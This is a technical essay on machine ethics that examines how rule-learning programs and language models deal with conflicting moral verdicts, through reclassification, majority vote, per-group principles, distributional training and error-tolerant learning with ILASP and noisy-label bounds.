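Under all of these policies, the program resolves the conflict by a fixed rule. Alternatively, the ethicist can reconsider both verdicts and decide which one to change. The philosopher Marcello Guarini (2006) examined this kind of revision in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*. He trained a neural network to classify cases of killing and letting die as morally acceptable or unacceptable, without giving it any moral principles. He concluded that some classification may be possible without principles, but that principles best explain reclassification, in which people change their verdict on a case.

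A principle helps resolve contradictions like the one between the cancer and antibiotic verdicts. Suppose one ethicist gave both. The ethicist can't tell from the numbers which verdict is wrong, so has to ask what could justify each. If the ethicist decides that doctors should respect even confused refusals, the ethicist keeps the antibiotic verdict and reclassifies the cancer and surgery patients. If the ethicist decides that doctors should challenge a confused refusal when a lot is at stake, the ethicist drops the antibiotic verdict. Either way, the case base becomes consistent, and the order in which the verdicts were given doesn't determine which one is kept.

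The test for contradictions is well suited to this process because, when a new verdict fails, the program can show the ethicist every stored verdict that conflicts with it, including those on patients the ethicist may not have thought about for months. Under the consistency rule, the program uses this information only to reject the new verdict.

Reclassification is also risky, because an ethicist may give up a correct verdict to keep an attractive principle. A committed utilitarian could reclassify cases until they all fit utilitarianism, including the case that led the Andersons to reject that theory.

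It also works best when one person gave both verdicts. An ethicist can reconsider a colleague's verdict but has no authority to change it. If two ethicists have compared their reasons and each still stands by their own answer, the program is left with two sincere verdicts, and no principle can fit both.

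## Combining divided verdicts by majority vote or by separate principles

When two ethicists give opposite verdicts and both stand by them, a program can ask more people and store the majority's answer. The Andersons had earlier wanted machines to stay out of contested decisions, but they tried this method with two colleagues in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* (Awad, Anderson and colleagues, 2020). They stored the public's majority answer to each of sixteen dilemmas for driverless cars and learned a principle from those answers.

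Awad and colleagues divide the work between experts and the public. Experts choose the features that describe each dilemma, and the public's preferences break the tie when experts can't agree on what to do. Their example is a German committee, formed in 2016, that drafted guidelines for automated vehicles. The committee forbade offsetting victims against one another, but added in the same rule that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Awad and colleagues find this vagueness understandable, because choosing between two defensible positions is a large responsibility for a few experts. Whether the public should break such ties is a separate question from whether counting votes produces a usable principle.

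### Sixteen dilemmas and one rule

The verdicts came from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a driverless car should spare when it can't avoid killing someone. In each of the sixteen dilemmas, the car can continue or swerve, and one option kills two people while the other kills one. The pair are male and the single person is female, or the reverse, and only one side is crossing legally. Everyone is an adult in half of the dilemmas and a child in the other half.

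About 1,200 people gave about 15,500 answers. The site's users are mostly male, college-educated and in their twenties or thirties, so Awad and colleagues recommend a nationally representative sample for any real policy.

Each option gets a score on six duties: to spare persons, females, adults, law-abiding people, males and the young. In one dilemma, continuing kills two men who are crossing legally, and swerving kills a woman who is crossing illegally. The majority said the car should swerve. The differences between the two options' scores, in the order the duties are listed above, are (1, −2, 1, 3, 4, 0).

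In all sixteen dilemmas, the majority spared whoever was crossing legally. In eight of them, this meant killing two people to save one.

The dilemmas also come in pairs that differ only in whether the car has to swerve to save a given side. None of the six duties concerns swerving, so the program represents both dilemmas in a pair identically. If the majority had preferred the car to stay on course whoever was in the way, the experts' choice of features would have made the majority's verdicts on each pair contradict each other. This didn't happen because the majority gave the same answer to both dilemmas in each pair.

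Awad and colleagues learned a principle from these verdicts in two ways. The Andersons' usual method, which starts with a clause that covers everything and raises its minimums, produced two clauses. Both allow the preferred option to do up to 2 worse on legality. Awad and colleagues thought these clauses were too loose to state the public's policy clearly, so they also used the Find-S algorithm. It starts with a clause that covers nothing and lowers each minimum only as far as the positive cases require. The result is easy to check by hand, since each minimum is the lowest value for that duty in any positive case.

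The check reveals a mistake in the manuscript dated April 2020, two months before the journal *Artificial Intelligence* accepted the paper. The manuscript presents the Find-S clause as a summary of the public's policy, but the table that derives the clause uses the verdicts of a policy Awad and colleagues had invented to demonstrate their method. The invented policy spares law-abiding adults but, among children, spares the larger group. Its verdicts differ from the majority's in four dilemmas.

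| Duty to spare | Minimum in the manuscript | Minimum from the majority verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Persons | −1 | −1 |
| Females | any value | any value |
| Adults | −1 | −1 |
| Law-abiding people | −3 | 3 |
| Males | any value | any value |
| The young | 0 | −1 |

The manuscript's clause covers negative cases. For example, the mirror image of the case with the two men and the woman is (−1, 2, −1, −3, −4, 0), which meets every minimum. The clause therefore makes swerving and continuing each preferable to the other, and it does the same in all eight dilemmas about adults. Awad and colleagues state that a Find-S clause never covers a negative case, but this is true only if a single clause can fit all the verdicts, and none fits the invented policy.

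The majority's verdicts do fit a single clause, which requires a difference of at least 3 on legality and covers no negative case. The clause also supports Awad and colleagues' interpretation that an action may sacrifice more people as long as it does better on legality. Their conclusion about the public's policy is right, although their table doesn't support it.

Even the corrected clause is a poor guide to other crashes. Suppose a car must kill either one woman or two, all of them adults crossing legally. Scored like the manuscript's own examples, killing one is better by 1 on persons, females, adults and legality. That difference on legality is too small for either option to be preferable under the corrected clause. Under the looser two-clause principle, each option is preferable to the other. Both principles therefore allow the car to kill either one woman or two. The public surely doesn't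 want this, but no dilemma varied only the number of people killed, because the researchers had paired outcomes that differed as much as possible.

### When a majority is more reliable than its members

Awad and colleagues defend the public vote mainly on political grounds. It produces a decision, promotes democratic values, and may make people more willing to accept driverless cars. They chose majority rule because it is simple, easy to interpret, and works well when there are only two options.

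Another argument for majority vote is that majorities are more likely to be right. It goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785 and is known as the Condorcet jury theorem. Suppose five ethicists judge a case independently, and each has a 70% chance of being right. All five are right 17% of the time, exactly four are right 36% of the time, and exactly three are right 31% of the time, so the majority is right 84% of the time. With 25 such ethicists, the figure rises to 98%.

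The theorem assumes that the case has a right answer, that each judge is more likely to be right than wrong, and that the judges' errors are independent. If each judge is instead more likely to be wrong, the majority is less reliable than a single judge. For example, if each of the five ethicists has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right 32% of the time, and adding more ethicists of the same kind lowers the figure further.

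Errors are not independent if something misleads all the judges at once. Suppose one case in five has a misleading description, and each ethicist has a 10% chance of judging such a case correctly and an 85% chance on the others. Each is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of five is right 78% of the time instead of 84%. Adding ethicists cannot raise this above 80%, because a large panel is almost always wrong about the misleading cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments suggest this is a real danger. The wording of the disaster problem shifted philosophers' answers by 47 percentage points, so a panel that reads one version would probably share the same bias. Varying the wording and order between judges would help.

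The theorem is most useful against slips and passing moods, since these are errors and are often independent. It also gives a reason to ask the same ethicist about a case on several days and store the most common answer, provided the ethicist doesn't just repeat the first answer from memory.

Majority voting is much less useful when ethicists have lasting differences in moral view. The result then depends mainly on how many members of each school are on the panel, which doesn't show which school, if either, is right. In Räsänen and colleagues' survey, 75% of theists but only 3.7% of atheists disagreed that voluntary euthanasia is permissible. If a panel's members answered in these proportions, a majority would reject euthanasia once theists made up more than about 65% of the panel.

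*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) argues that combining people's judgments can't replace moral theory. Designers still have to make moral choices about whose judgments count, how to collect them and which procedure to use to combine them. The Moral Machine study supports this argument. The researchers' choice of features could have made the majority contradict itself, and their choice of dilemmas meant the principle could not imply that killing one person is better than killing two.

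### Can majorities contradict each other?

A majority is not a person, so there is no obvious reason to expect its verdicts to be consistent. With MedEthEx's kind of principle, however, they always are if four conditions hold:

- The number of judges is odd.
- Every judge gives a verdict on every choice.
- The program uses the same duty values for all of them.
- No judge's own verdicts contradict each other.

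The proof relies on the fact that if no principle fits the majority's verdicts, either one of them fails the test on its own or two of them clash. If one failed on its own, every judge who gave it would have contradicted themselves. If two clashed, at least one judge would have contradicted themselves by giving both, because more than half of the judges gave each one. The last condition rules out judges who contradict themselves, so some principle must fit all the majority's verdicts.

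With five ethicists, for instance, a majority has at least three members, so any two majorities share at least one ethicist. The ethicists don't have to agree about anything else, or even be good judges. The odd number matters only because it prevents ties.

The proof also shows that two large majorities can contradict each other only if many judges contradict themselves. If 60% of the judges gave one verdict and 70% gave another that contradicts it, at least 30% gave both, and the program could ask those judges to reconsider.

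The result is a special case of a theorem in judgment aggregation, which studies how to combine several people's answers to connected yes-or-no questions. *Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, 2016) introduces the subject with an example of three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable if there was a binding contract and the defendant broke it.

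| | Was there a contract? | Was it broken? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second judge | Yes | No | No |
| Third judge | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority finds that the defendant broke a contract and isn't liable. Any two of the majority's three answers could be true together, but all three can't. Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe proved in 2007 that majority voting is guaranteed to be consistent if and only if every inconsistent set of answers contains one answer that is impossible by itself or two that can't both be true. Endriss notes that checking whether a set of questions has this property is computationally very hard in general. Designers who use the Andersons' kind of principle don't have to check, because the pairwise test works for any set of cases.

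The Moral Machine data don't meet the conditions. The least-answered dilemma received about 400 answers, so at least two-thirds of the 1,200 users never judged it. The most-answered one received about 1,800, more than the number of users, so some users must have judged it more than once.

When different people judge different cases, even unanimous verdicts can conflict. Suppose three ethicists judge only MedEthEx's cancer patient, and all say the doctor should try again. Three others judge only the misinformed antibiotic patient, and all say the doctor should accept his refusal. Nobody has contradicted themselves, but no principle fits both verdicts. The obvious remedy is to have both groups judge both patients. The Moral Machine majorities avoided contradictions because they all favoured the law-abiding side by 3, but the method of collecting answers did not guarantee this.

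### Majorities that no single clause can fit

The proof also depends on letting a principle have several clauses. A designer might want only one clause, because a single list of minimums is easier to read, and Find-S always produces a single clause. With only one clause, a contradiction can involve three verdicts at once, and majority voting can fail as it did in the contract case.

Suppose three ethicists each rank a different duty first and prefer whichever action does better on it. They judge three pairs of actions. For each pair, the table gives the first action's duty differences from the second on harm, benefit and autonomy, and shows which ethicists prefer the first action.

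| Duty differences | Ranks harm first | Ranks benefit first | Ranks autonomy first | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −1) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| (1, −1, 1) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| (−1, 1, 1) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each ethicist follows a principle with one clause, such as a difference of at least 1 on harm, but no single clause fits the majority's verdicts. A clause that covers all three cases can't set a minimum above −1 for any duty, so it also covers every mirror image, such as (−1, −1, 1). A clause that covers two of the cases also covers the mirror image of the third, so a principle needs three clauses to fit all three verdicts. A program that only compared verdicts in pairs wouldn't detect the problem, because one clause can fit any two of them.

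### Majorities that go in a circle

Even when a principle fits the majority's verdicts, a machine may be unable to act on it. Suppose a robot can take action A, B or C, and everyone agrees on how well each action satisfies three duties.

| Action | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 2 |

Three ethicists each ignore a different duty and add the scores on the other two. The one who ignores autonomy ranks the actions A, B, C. The one who ignores benefit ranks them C, A, B, and the one who ignores harm ranks them B, C, A. By two votes to one, the panel prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox, which Endriss treats as another case of inconsistent majority judgments.

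If the program gave each duty a weight, it couldn't fit these three verdicts, because their duty differences add up to zero. A principle made of clauses can fit them, since every pair passes the test for contradictions. But the robot still has no acceptable action. Awad and colleagues define an acceptable action as one to which no other action is strictly preferable, and here each action has another that is preferable to it. They also suggest using the principle to sort actions from best to worst, but because these preferences form a circle, the result can depend on the order in which the program listed the actions.

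A designer can avoid circular results by asking each ethicist to rank the actions and using a voting rule that always produces a winner or a tie. But different rules can produce different winners from the same rankings, so the designer's choice of rule may determine what the robot does.

### A separate principle for each group

Majority voting also discards information, because the learner receives the same verdict whether 51% or 99% of the judges gave it. A program could instead give larger majorities more weight. If the judges' differences persist, the same minority may lose every contested case. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this danger, the "tyranny of the majority", and rely on expert oversight to limit it.

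A program could learn a separate principle for each group of ethicists who agree, instead of combining everyone's verdicts. The test for contradictions can help form the groups. Two ethicists can share a principle if none of their verdicts clash, and because each contradiction is between two verdicts, a larger group can share one if every pair of its members can. An ethicist who agrees with nobody gets a principle of their own. With more groups, each principle is based on fewer verdicts and involves more guesswork.

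Grouping people by their verdicts may work better than grouping them by labels such as "utilitarian" or "religious". *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) models how individual people classify the moral content of texts. It cites Orlikowski and colleagues, who found that models given information about the people who labelled the data often improve by learning each person's habits, not patterns shared by a demographic group. If the same is true of ethicists, knowing someone's school of thought would be a poor substitute for seeing their verdicts.

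Separate principles let each group keep its view, but the machine still has to choose which principle to follow when they conflict. Suppose MedEthEx had one principle for ethicists who accept its four training verdicts, and another for ethicists who think doctors should accept even the misinformed antibiotic patient's refusal. The second group's view requires accepting the patient's refusal in all eighteen possible cases, while the first group's verdicts require accepting it in eleven, require trying again to change the patient's mind in five, and don't settle the other two.

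The safest policy is to act only where the groups agree. MedEthEx would then recommend accepting the refusal in eleven cases and leave five to the doctor. For the two open cases, the designers must decide whether a group with no settled view counts as objecting. Making that choice explicitly is better than pooling the verdicts under Canavotto's rule, where the antibiotic verdict decided both cases without anyone noticing that the first group had never taken a position. But acting only on agreement has the usual drawbacks of abstention.

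Another policy is to count each principle's verdict on a new case as a vote. Awad and colleagues describe a method of this kind by Noothigattu and colleagues, who used each participant's answers about a few alternatives to learn how that participant would rank all of them, and then used a summary of these rankings to vote on new dilemmas. Learning principles before voting helps when people have judged different cases, because every principle can be applied to every case. If each principle gives consistent answers, majorities between two options will be consistent too. The drawback is that many of the votes are the program's guesses about what people would have said.

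The machine could also follow the principle of whoever the decision affects. A patient could choose in advance between a doctor who challenges confused refusals and one who doesn't. This approach respects disagreement better than a vote, but it only works if the decision mainly affects one person. A driverless car, for example, can't follow both its passenger's principle and a pedestrian's when the two conflict.

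### Looking for common ground

Sometimes groups disagree less than their rules suggest. *Finding Common Ground for Incoherent Horn Expressions* (Ozaki, Rehman and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to combine rules from several stakeholders by adding exceptions. In its example, a police robot finds a child smoking where smoking is forbidden. One stakeholder's rule is to call the police about any illegal activity, and another's is to alert the parents if a child is responsible. Everyone agrees that the robot shouldn't do both.

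The algorithm treats the first stakeholder's rule as having exceptions they didn't mention. It applies the legal principle that a specific law overrides a general one. It narrows the first rule so that the robot calls the police about illegal activity by adults, and leaves the second rule unchanged.

Ozaki and colleagues set six requirements for a common ground. Among other things, the combined rules must not clash, each must derive from some stakeholder's rule, and each stakeholder's rules must be kept, at least in a weaker form. No combined rule may directly oppose what a stakeholder recommended. They justify this last requirement with the moral idea that everyone's interests deserve equal weight. They prove that if the stakeholders' rules taken together contain no redundant rules, circular chains or direct conflicts, a common ground exists and a program can find it efficiently.

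The ban on direct conflicts excludes the hardest disagreements. If one stakeholder says to call the police about an illegal activity and another says to alert the parents instead, neither rule is more specific, and adding an exception would not resolve the conflict. Two ethicists who give opposite verdicts on the same patient conflict in the same way.

The method also favors whoever states the more specific rule. The stakeholder who mentioned children kept their whole rule, while the other lost part of theirs. That seems right for the smoking child, since the other stakeholder may not have thought about children. But if they had, and still wanted the robot to call the police, the algorithm would have overruled a real moral view by treating it as an oversight. Asking them before narrowing their rule would prevent this.

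### Training language models on the spread of verdicts

Researchers can train a language model to match the share of people who chose each answer, without reducing divided verdicts to a single answer, such as the majority's, or sorting people into groups. If 60% of people would try again with a patient who refuses and 40% would accept the refusal, the model should assign those probabilities to the two answers.

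Language models don't reflect divided human verdicts well by default. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2024 finding by Takemoto that larger models agree closely with the public's overall preferences in the Moral Machine dilemmas, but choose the preferred side almost every time, even where people are more divided. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares models with people on 1,618 real dilemmas from an online advice forum and finds systematic differences in the spread of verdicts and the values used to justify them. To reduce these differences, it uses a prompt that gives the model a profile of values to consider, with no further training.

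Part of the problem comes from how developers train chatbots. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, makes it worse at matching a target distribution. The paper's alternative method trains a model to produce the full range of valid answers. In 21 comparisons with models that had not been instruction-tuned, the method matched target distributions better in ten, equally well in ten and worse in one. The test datasets were not part of the training, which matters for ethics because a machine will face choices that nobody has voted on.

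Training on people's moral decisions can also teach a model when to express indecision. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) describes training four openly available models on 3,960 human decisions about which patient should receive a kidney. None of the models ever expressed indecision before training. Afterwards, they did so in a substantial fraction of their responses and predicted people's decisions much better. They also moved closer to people's preferences on particular features, such as how often each patient drank alcohol, but still failed to predict people's answers in a large portion of the scenarios.

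Some researchers combine this approach with separate models for different groups. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes a 2024 system by Feng and colleagues in which models of different communities, such as Democrats and Republicans in the United States, each answer a question, and another model combines their answers according to each community's share of the population. The 2026 paper's method instead trains on data on how people's values are distributed on every question, so nobody has to decide in advance which communities matter.

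It is less clear that models learn which cases are contested. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) trained models to detect sexism in Arabic comments, using either the share of people who gave each label or each person's own labels. These training methods changed which comments the models and people agreed on more than they changed the overall level of agreement. Models trained on the shares rated contested comments as only slightly more contested than unanimous ones. At telling the two apart, they beat a simple method based on word frequencies by 0.01 to 0.08 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A program that relied on such a model to decide when to abstain would often abstain in the wrong cases.

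Even an accurate distribution of verdicts doesn't determine what a machine should do. If the machine always gives the most common answer, it follows majority rule. If it picks answers at random in proportion to their support, it sometimes gives the minority's answer, but it treats similar patients differently. With a 60 to 40 split, two patients in identical situations would receive opposite recommendations 48% of the time. Random choice might be a fair way to allocate a robot's use between people with conflicting claims, but it is hard to justify to a patient whose doctor gave up because of a computer's random choice.

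A distribution of verdicts also mixes noise with lasting disagreement. In Boerstler and colleagues' kidney study, about two-fifths of the disagreement between people on controversial choices appeared to be occasion noise, which is variation in one person's answers to the same question at different times. A model trained on one answer from each person would reproduce that noise as if it were a difference in moral view.

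## Learning a principle that may get some cases wrong

A program can store every verdict, including contradictory ones, and still learn a single principle if its designers let the principle get some verdicts wrong. This policy, error tolerance, suits verdicts that come from slips or passing moods, because a good principle shouldn't be adjusted to fit them. MedEthEx and GenEth can't use it because they require a principle that fits every stored verdict.

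### The price of a missed verdict

ILASP, a rule-learning program from Imperial College London, does not have that requirement. It learns answer set programs, sets of logical rules that can include defaults and exceptions, such as "birds fly unless they are abnormal". Dyoub and colleagues chose the same kind of rules for their ethical agents because ethical rules also allow exceptions.

Law, Russo and Broda (2018), in *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples*, extended ILASP to examples that may carry the wrong label. Each example has a penalty, and the program searches for the set of rules *H* with the lowest score:

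*score(H) = length of H + total penalty of the examples that H misses*

A longer rule is worthwhile only if it reduces the penalties by more than it increases the length. Without the length term, the program could fit almost any mistake by adding a rule for it.

A penalty can also be infinite. Rules that miss an example with an infinite penalty get an infinite score, which ILASP never accepts, so the verdict is binding. If every verdict is binding, the rules must fit all of them, as in GenEth, and two contradictory verdicts mean there is no solution. A hospital could make its unanimous verdicts binding and give the divided ones finite penalties.

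### Ten verdicts

Suppose a designer applies this score to a principle like MedEthEx's. Each clause has length 3, and each missed verdict has a penalty of 1. The principle misses a verdict if it fails to cover the case or covers its mirror image.

Ten ethicists judge the case of the cancer patient. Seven say that the doctor should try again to persuade him, and three say that the doctor should accept his refusal. A single clause can fit either group. Fitting the seven gives a total of 6 (3 for the clause and 3 in penalties), while fitting the three gives 10 (3 for the clause and 7 in penalties). The lower total is preferred, so error tolerance amounts to a majority vote on identical cases, and its reliability depends on the jury theorem's conditions.

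The result is less familiar when the cases are similar but not identical. Suppose eight of the ten ethicists judge only the case of the patient who believes the false rumours, and say the doctor should accept his refusal, (0, −2, 2). The other two judge only the cancer patient's case, and say the doctor should try again, (2, 2, −2). The verdicts pass the test for contradictions, so some principle fits all ten, but it needs two clauses.

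| Principle | Length | Verdicts missed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clauses | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Accept every refusal | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Accept harmless refusals, challenge harmful ones | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The learner adopts the principle of accepting every refusal and treats both verdicts on the cancer patient as errors. (Some stricter single clauses also score 5, but the Andersons' learner is designed to restrict as few duties as possible.) Nobody had disagreed with the two ethicists who gave those verdicts, and the other eight might have agreed with them if asked.

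If four of the ten ethicists had judged the cancer patient's case and six had judged the other man's, accepting every refusal would have scored 7, and the two-clause principle would have won with a lower score of 6. Doubling every penalty in the original example has the same effect. The cancer patient's case then becomes an exception that the principle has to include. Whether the learner treats a verdict as an exception or an error therefore depends on how many people gave it and how much each clause adds to the score, neither of which has anything to do with the patient.

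Law and colleagues ran into this problem with a video in which people meet and part. They wanted ILASP to learn when a meeting starts or ends, but the group of people meeting changed at only 22 of the 24,530 moments in the data. With equal penalties, ILASP would probably have treated those 22 as noise and learned no rules, so the researchers gave each a penalty of 100. They could do this because they knew the rare moments were the ones that mattered. A designer who raises the penalty on a rare moral verdict is assuming that the verdict is right.

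Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) protect rare examples differently. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, they use ILASP to help software agents learn tasks despite faulty sensors. They warn that valid but infrequent examples may receive low penalties and be ignored, so they generate extra examples from the rules the program has already learned. This preserves a rare pattern once the program has learned it, but doesn't help with one the program has always treated as noise.

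### The penalty as a moral choice

A principle that fits all four of MedEthEx's training verdicts needs a separate clause for each, so MedEthEx learned four clauses. If each clause again has length 3, the lowest-scoring principle changes with the penalty as follows.

| Penalty per verdict | Clauses | Verdicts missed | Score | What the doctor should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | No recommendation |
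| 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 | Accept all four refusals, or try again with all four patients (a tie) |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 10 | Accept the religious patient's refusal, try again with the other three |
| 7 | 4 | 0 | 12 | Accept for religion and rumours, try again for cancer and surgery |

No ethicist changes a verdict in this table. With a penalty of 4, the learner drops the verdict on the rumours patient, who turned down a drug for minor symptoms, because a single clause can then handle both the cancer and the surgery patients. That clause also supports trying again with the rumours patient, so the learner overrules the ethicist about him to save two clauses.

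Preferring short rules is a sensible way to avoid fitting a rule to mistaken judgments. But a judgment isn't mistaken just because it takes an extra clause to explain, and someone has to decide how much complexity to accept to treat a patient correctly. In *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs*, Law, Russo and Broda (2020) mention a newer system that lets users define their own scoring function. A hospital could use one to set higher penalties for errors where more is at stake for the patient, but it would still have to choose the penalties.

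The penalty for getting a case wrong can also depend on how many ethicists agree about it. ILASP does roughly this if it stores each ethicist's verdict separately. When five ethicists split three to two, a rule that sides with the majority incurs one penalty point fewer than one that sides with the minority. When they are unanimous, the difference is five points. ILASP therefore overrides narrow majorities first when a simpler rule requires going against some verdicts. Anderson and Anderson suggest something similar for GenEth, a probabilistic version of inductive logic programming in which the size of the majority would determine each clause's certainty. Their version has the advantage that a doctor could see how certain each clause is, whereas ILASP's finished rules don't show how close the vote was.

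### How many verdicts random error demands

Tolerating errors works only if correct verdicts outnumber them, and a small case base may have too few verdicts to show which are in the majority. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) worked out how many examples are enough. They assume that one of *N* possible rules is correct and that each example independently has the same chance *η*, below 50%, of being mislabeled.

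A rule that is wrong about a share *d* of cases disagrees with a stored verdict when the rule is wrong and the verdict is right, which has probability *d*(1 − *η*), or when the rule is right and the verdict is wrong, which has probability (1 − *d*)*η*. These add up to *η* + *d*(1 − 2*η*). The correct rule has *d* = 0, so it disagrees with a share *η* of the verdicts, and every worse rule disagrees with more. Given enough verdicts, the rule with the fewest disagreements is therefore very likely to be close to correct.

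Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, sets out the proof in full and gives this number of examples as sufficient:

*m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)*

Here *ε* is the largest share of cases the learned rule may get wrong, and *δ* is the acceptable chance of failure. The error rate *η* appears only in (1 − 2*η*)², which is 0.64 when 10% of verdicts are wrong and 0.16 when 30% are. The higher error rate therefore requires four times as many verdicts.

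The formula can be applied to MedEthEx because its eighteen possible cases have only 155 sets of answers that pass the test for contradictions. For a 95% chance of learning a rule that is wrong in fewer than 10% of cases, the formula requires about 2,700 verdicts if 10% of the verdicts are wrong and 10,900 if 30% are. If none are wrong, Angluin and Laird's simpler formula, ln(*N*/*δ*)/*ε*, requires 81. MedEthEx learned from four cases, and GenEth's driving example has six.

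The comparison is harsher than it needs to be, because the formula gives a number of cases that is always enough, not the smallest that could work. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* gives a bound that grows more slowly as the required accuracy rises, although it still quadruples between error rates of 10% and 30%. The formula also assumes that cases arrive at random, whereas the Andersons picked theirs to be informative. A designer could keep MedEthEx's four cases and ask several ethicists about each. If their errors are independent, five verdicts per case give a 97% chance that all four majorities are right when the error rate is 10%. At 30%, it takes 29 verdicts per case to pass 95%. A hospital could collect either total, 20 verdicts or 116.

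Error tolerance can't help when each case has only one verdict. Each of MedEthEx's clauses rests on a single verdict, so if that verdict is wrong, no other verdict on the same case can outweigh it. At an error rate of 10%, the chance that all four of MedEthEx's verdicts are right is 66%, and at 30% it is 24%. For the six driving verdicts, the chances are 53% and 12%. The Andersons chose inductive logic programming partly because it learns from very few examples, but a designer who wants to tolerate errors has to give up much of that advantage.

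Experiments with ILASP suggest that a few hundred examples can be enough to learn simple rules. Law and colleagues invented travellers with one to three preferences, such as avoiding long walks, and gave the program up to 200 comparisons between pairs of journeys. With 20% of the comparisons wrong, the learned preferences were over 90% accurate on average. With 40% wrong and up to 100 comparisons, accuracy was just under 80%. But the researchers chose at random which comparisons to make wrong, as the theory assumes.

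### Predicting from conflicting court decisions

Real judges don't err at random. Morello and colleagues tested several ways of tolerating conflict on 201 court decisions from the American data on police stops. The courts found that the police had enough suspicion in about 62% of these cases.

The researchers describe each case by up to eighteen factors, all of which count in the government's favour. An earlier win for the government applies to a new case that has all the same factors, with or without others. An earlier win for the driver applies to a new case that has no factors beyond those in the earlier one. This is the result model, which doesn't use the judges' reasons. When the applicable decisions conflict, the program can respond in four ways:

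- **Strict abstention:** predict an outcome only if every applicable decision supports it.
- **Majority:** count the applicable decisions on each side, and abstain if they tie.
- **Probabilistic majority:** count the decisions, but give the less reliable ones a smaller chance of casting a vote.
- **Log-odds aggregation:** combine the reliability of the decisions into a probability for each side. This is the researchers' new method.

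The last two methods need a reliability score for each earlier decision. The program finds all the other training cases to which the decision applies and checks how often the courts ruled the same way. If a decision applies to ten cases and the courts agreed with it in seven, its reliability is 70%. The program also tracks how much evidence there is, since seven cases out of ten is weaker evidence than seventy out of a hundred.

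The new method first discards redundant decisions. If two government wins apply and one has all the factors of the other and more, it keeps only the one with more factors, which is closer to the new case. It then calculates the odds that the government wins:

*odds = (g/(1 − g))^(1 − K) × product of r/(1 − r) for government wins × product of (1 − r)/r for driver wins*

In this formula, *r* is a decision's reliability, *g* is the government's share of all the training cases, and *K* is the number of decisions that remain. Each reliability score already reflects the government's tendency to win, so multiplying *K* of them would count that tendency *K* times. The first term corrects for this so that the tendency is counted only once.

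One driver in the data was nervous, refused consent to a search and gave suspicious or inconsistent answers, and the court also noted a factor labelled "other". Two earlier government wins applied, with three and two of these factors, and so did one driver win with all four. The majority method therefore predicted that the government would win. The new method dropped the government win with two factors and compared the remaining pair. If the government win had a reliability of 70% and the driver win 90%, the odds would be about 0.61 × 2.33 × 0.11 = 0.16, which gives the government a 14% chance. (Those two reliabilities are invented, but the method did correctly predict that the driver would win.)

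Morello and colleagues repeatedly trained each method on 80% of the cases and tested it on the rest. They scored each method with F1, which combines the share of its predictions of an outcome that are right with the share of cases with that outcome that it finds. They averaged F1 over both outcomes. A perfect score is 1. For the overall score, they counted every abstention as a prediction for the government. They also tested a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees.

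| Method | Cases decided | F1 on decided cases | F1 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict abstention | 69% | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Majority | 83% | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Probabilistic majority | 86% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Log-odds aggregation | 86% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Random forest | 100% | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Strict abstention does best on the cases it decides, partly because those are the easier ones. Its overall score is the lowest only because a default prediction replaces its abstentions. A medical adviser could pass those cases to a doctor instead, which would make the score of 0.84 on decided cases more relevant. The other methods' overall scores differ by less than 0.02, and each test set had only about 40 cases, so the experiment doesn't show that weighing precedents by reliability works much better than counting them. It does show that a program can tolerate conflicting precedents and still predict about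 as well as a standard statistical method, while naming the decisions it relied on.

The new method's clearest benefit is that it estimates its own confidence. When the researchers made it abstain on its least confident predictions, its score on the rest rose. It abstained on some cases in which all the applicable precedents agreed, and was confident about some in which they conflicted. Agreement among stored verdicts is therefore an imperfect guide to when a program should abstain.

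These results may not carry over to ethicists. The courts were all applying the same legal standard, whereas ethicists may disagree about the standard itself. The factors in the police cases all favour one side, while duties conflict when a patient refuses treatment. Courts usually decided the borderline cases in the data for the government, so any method that leans that way has an advantage. A case base of four or six verdicts would also provide very little data for calculating a reliability score.

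A more serious problem is that the score measures how often other judges reached the same result as an earlier decision. That is a sensible guide to what the next court will do, which is what Morello and colleagues wanted to predict. But applied to ethicists, it would give a popular mistake a higher score than a correct judgment that most of them rejected.

### When the dissenters share a view

All of these methods work best when errors are independent and scattered around one right answer. Angluin and Laird assume this outright. The log-odds method discards redundant precedents and assumes that the rest are independent signals of the true outcome once that outcome is fixed. Morello and colleagues acknowledge that the precedents aren't independent and that discarding redundant ones only partly corrects for this.

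The error rate can vary from case to case without much harm, as long as it stays below 50% on each one. Diochnos notes that this is more realistic, since experts find some examples harder to label than others. But an example adapted from Angluin and Laird shows that an average below 50% is not enough. Suppose a doctor should accept the refusals of two types of patient. One type makes up 10% of cases, and ethicists misjudge it 60% of the time. They misjudge the other type 48% of the time. The correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of the verdicts. A rule that is wrong about every patient of the rarer type disagrees with only 47.2%, so the learner selects it, and collecting more verdicts makes this choice more certain.

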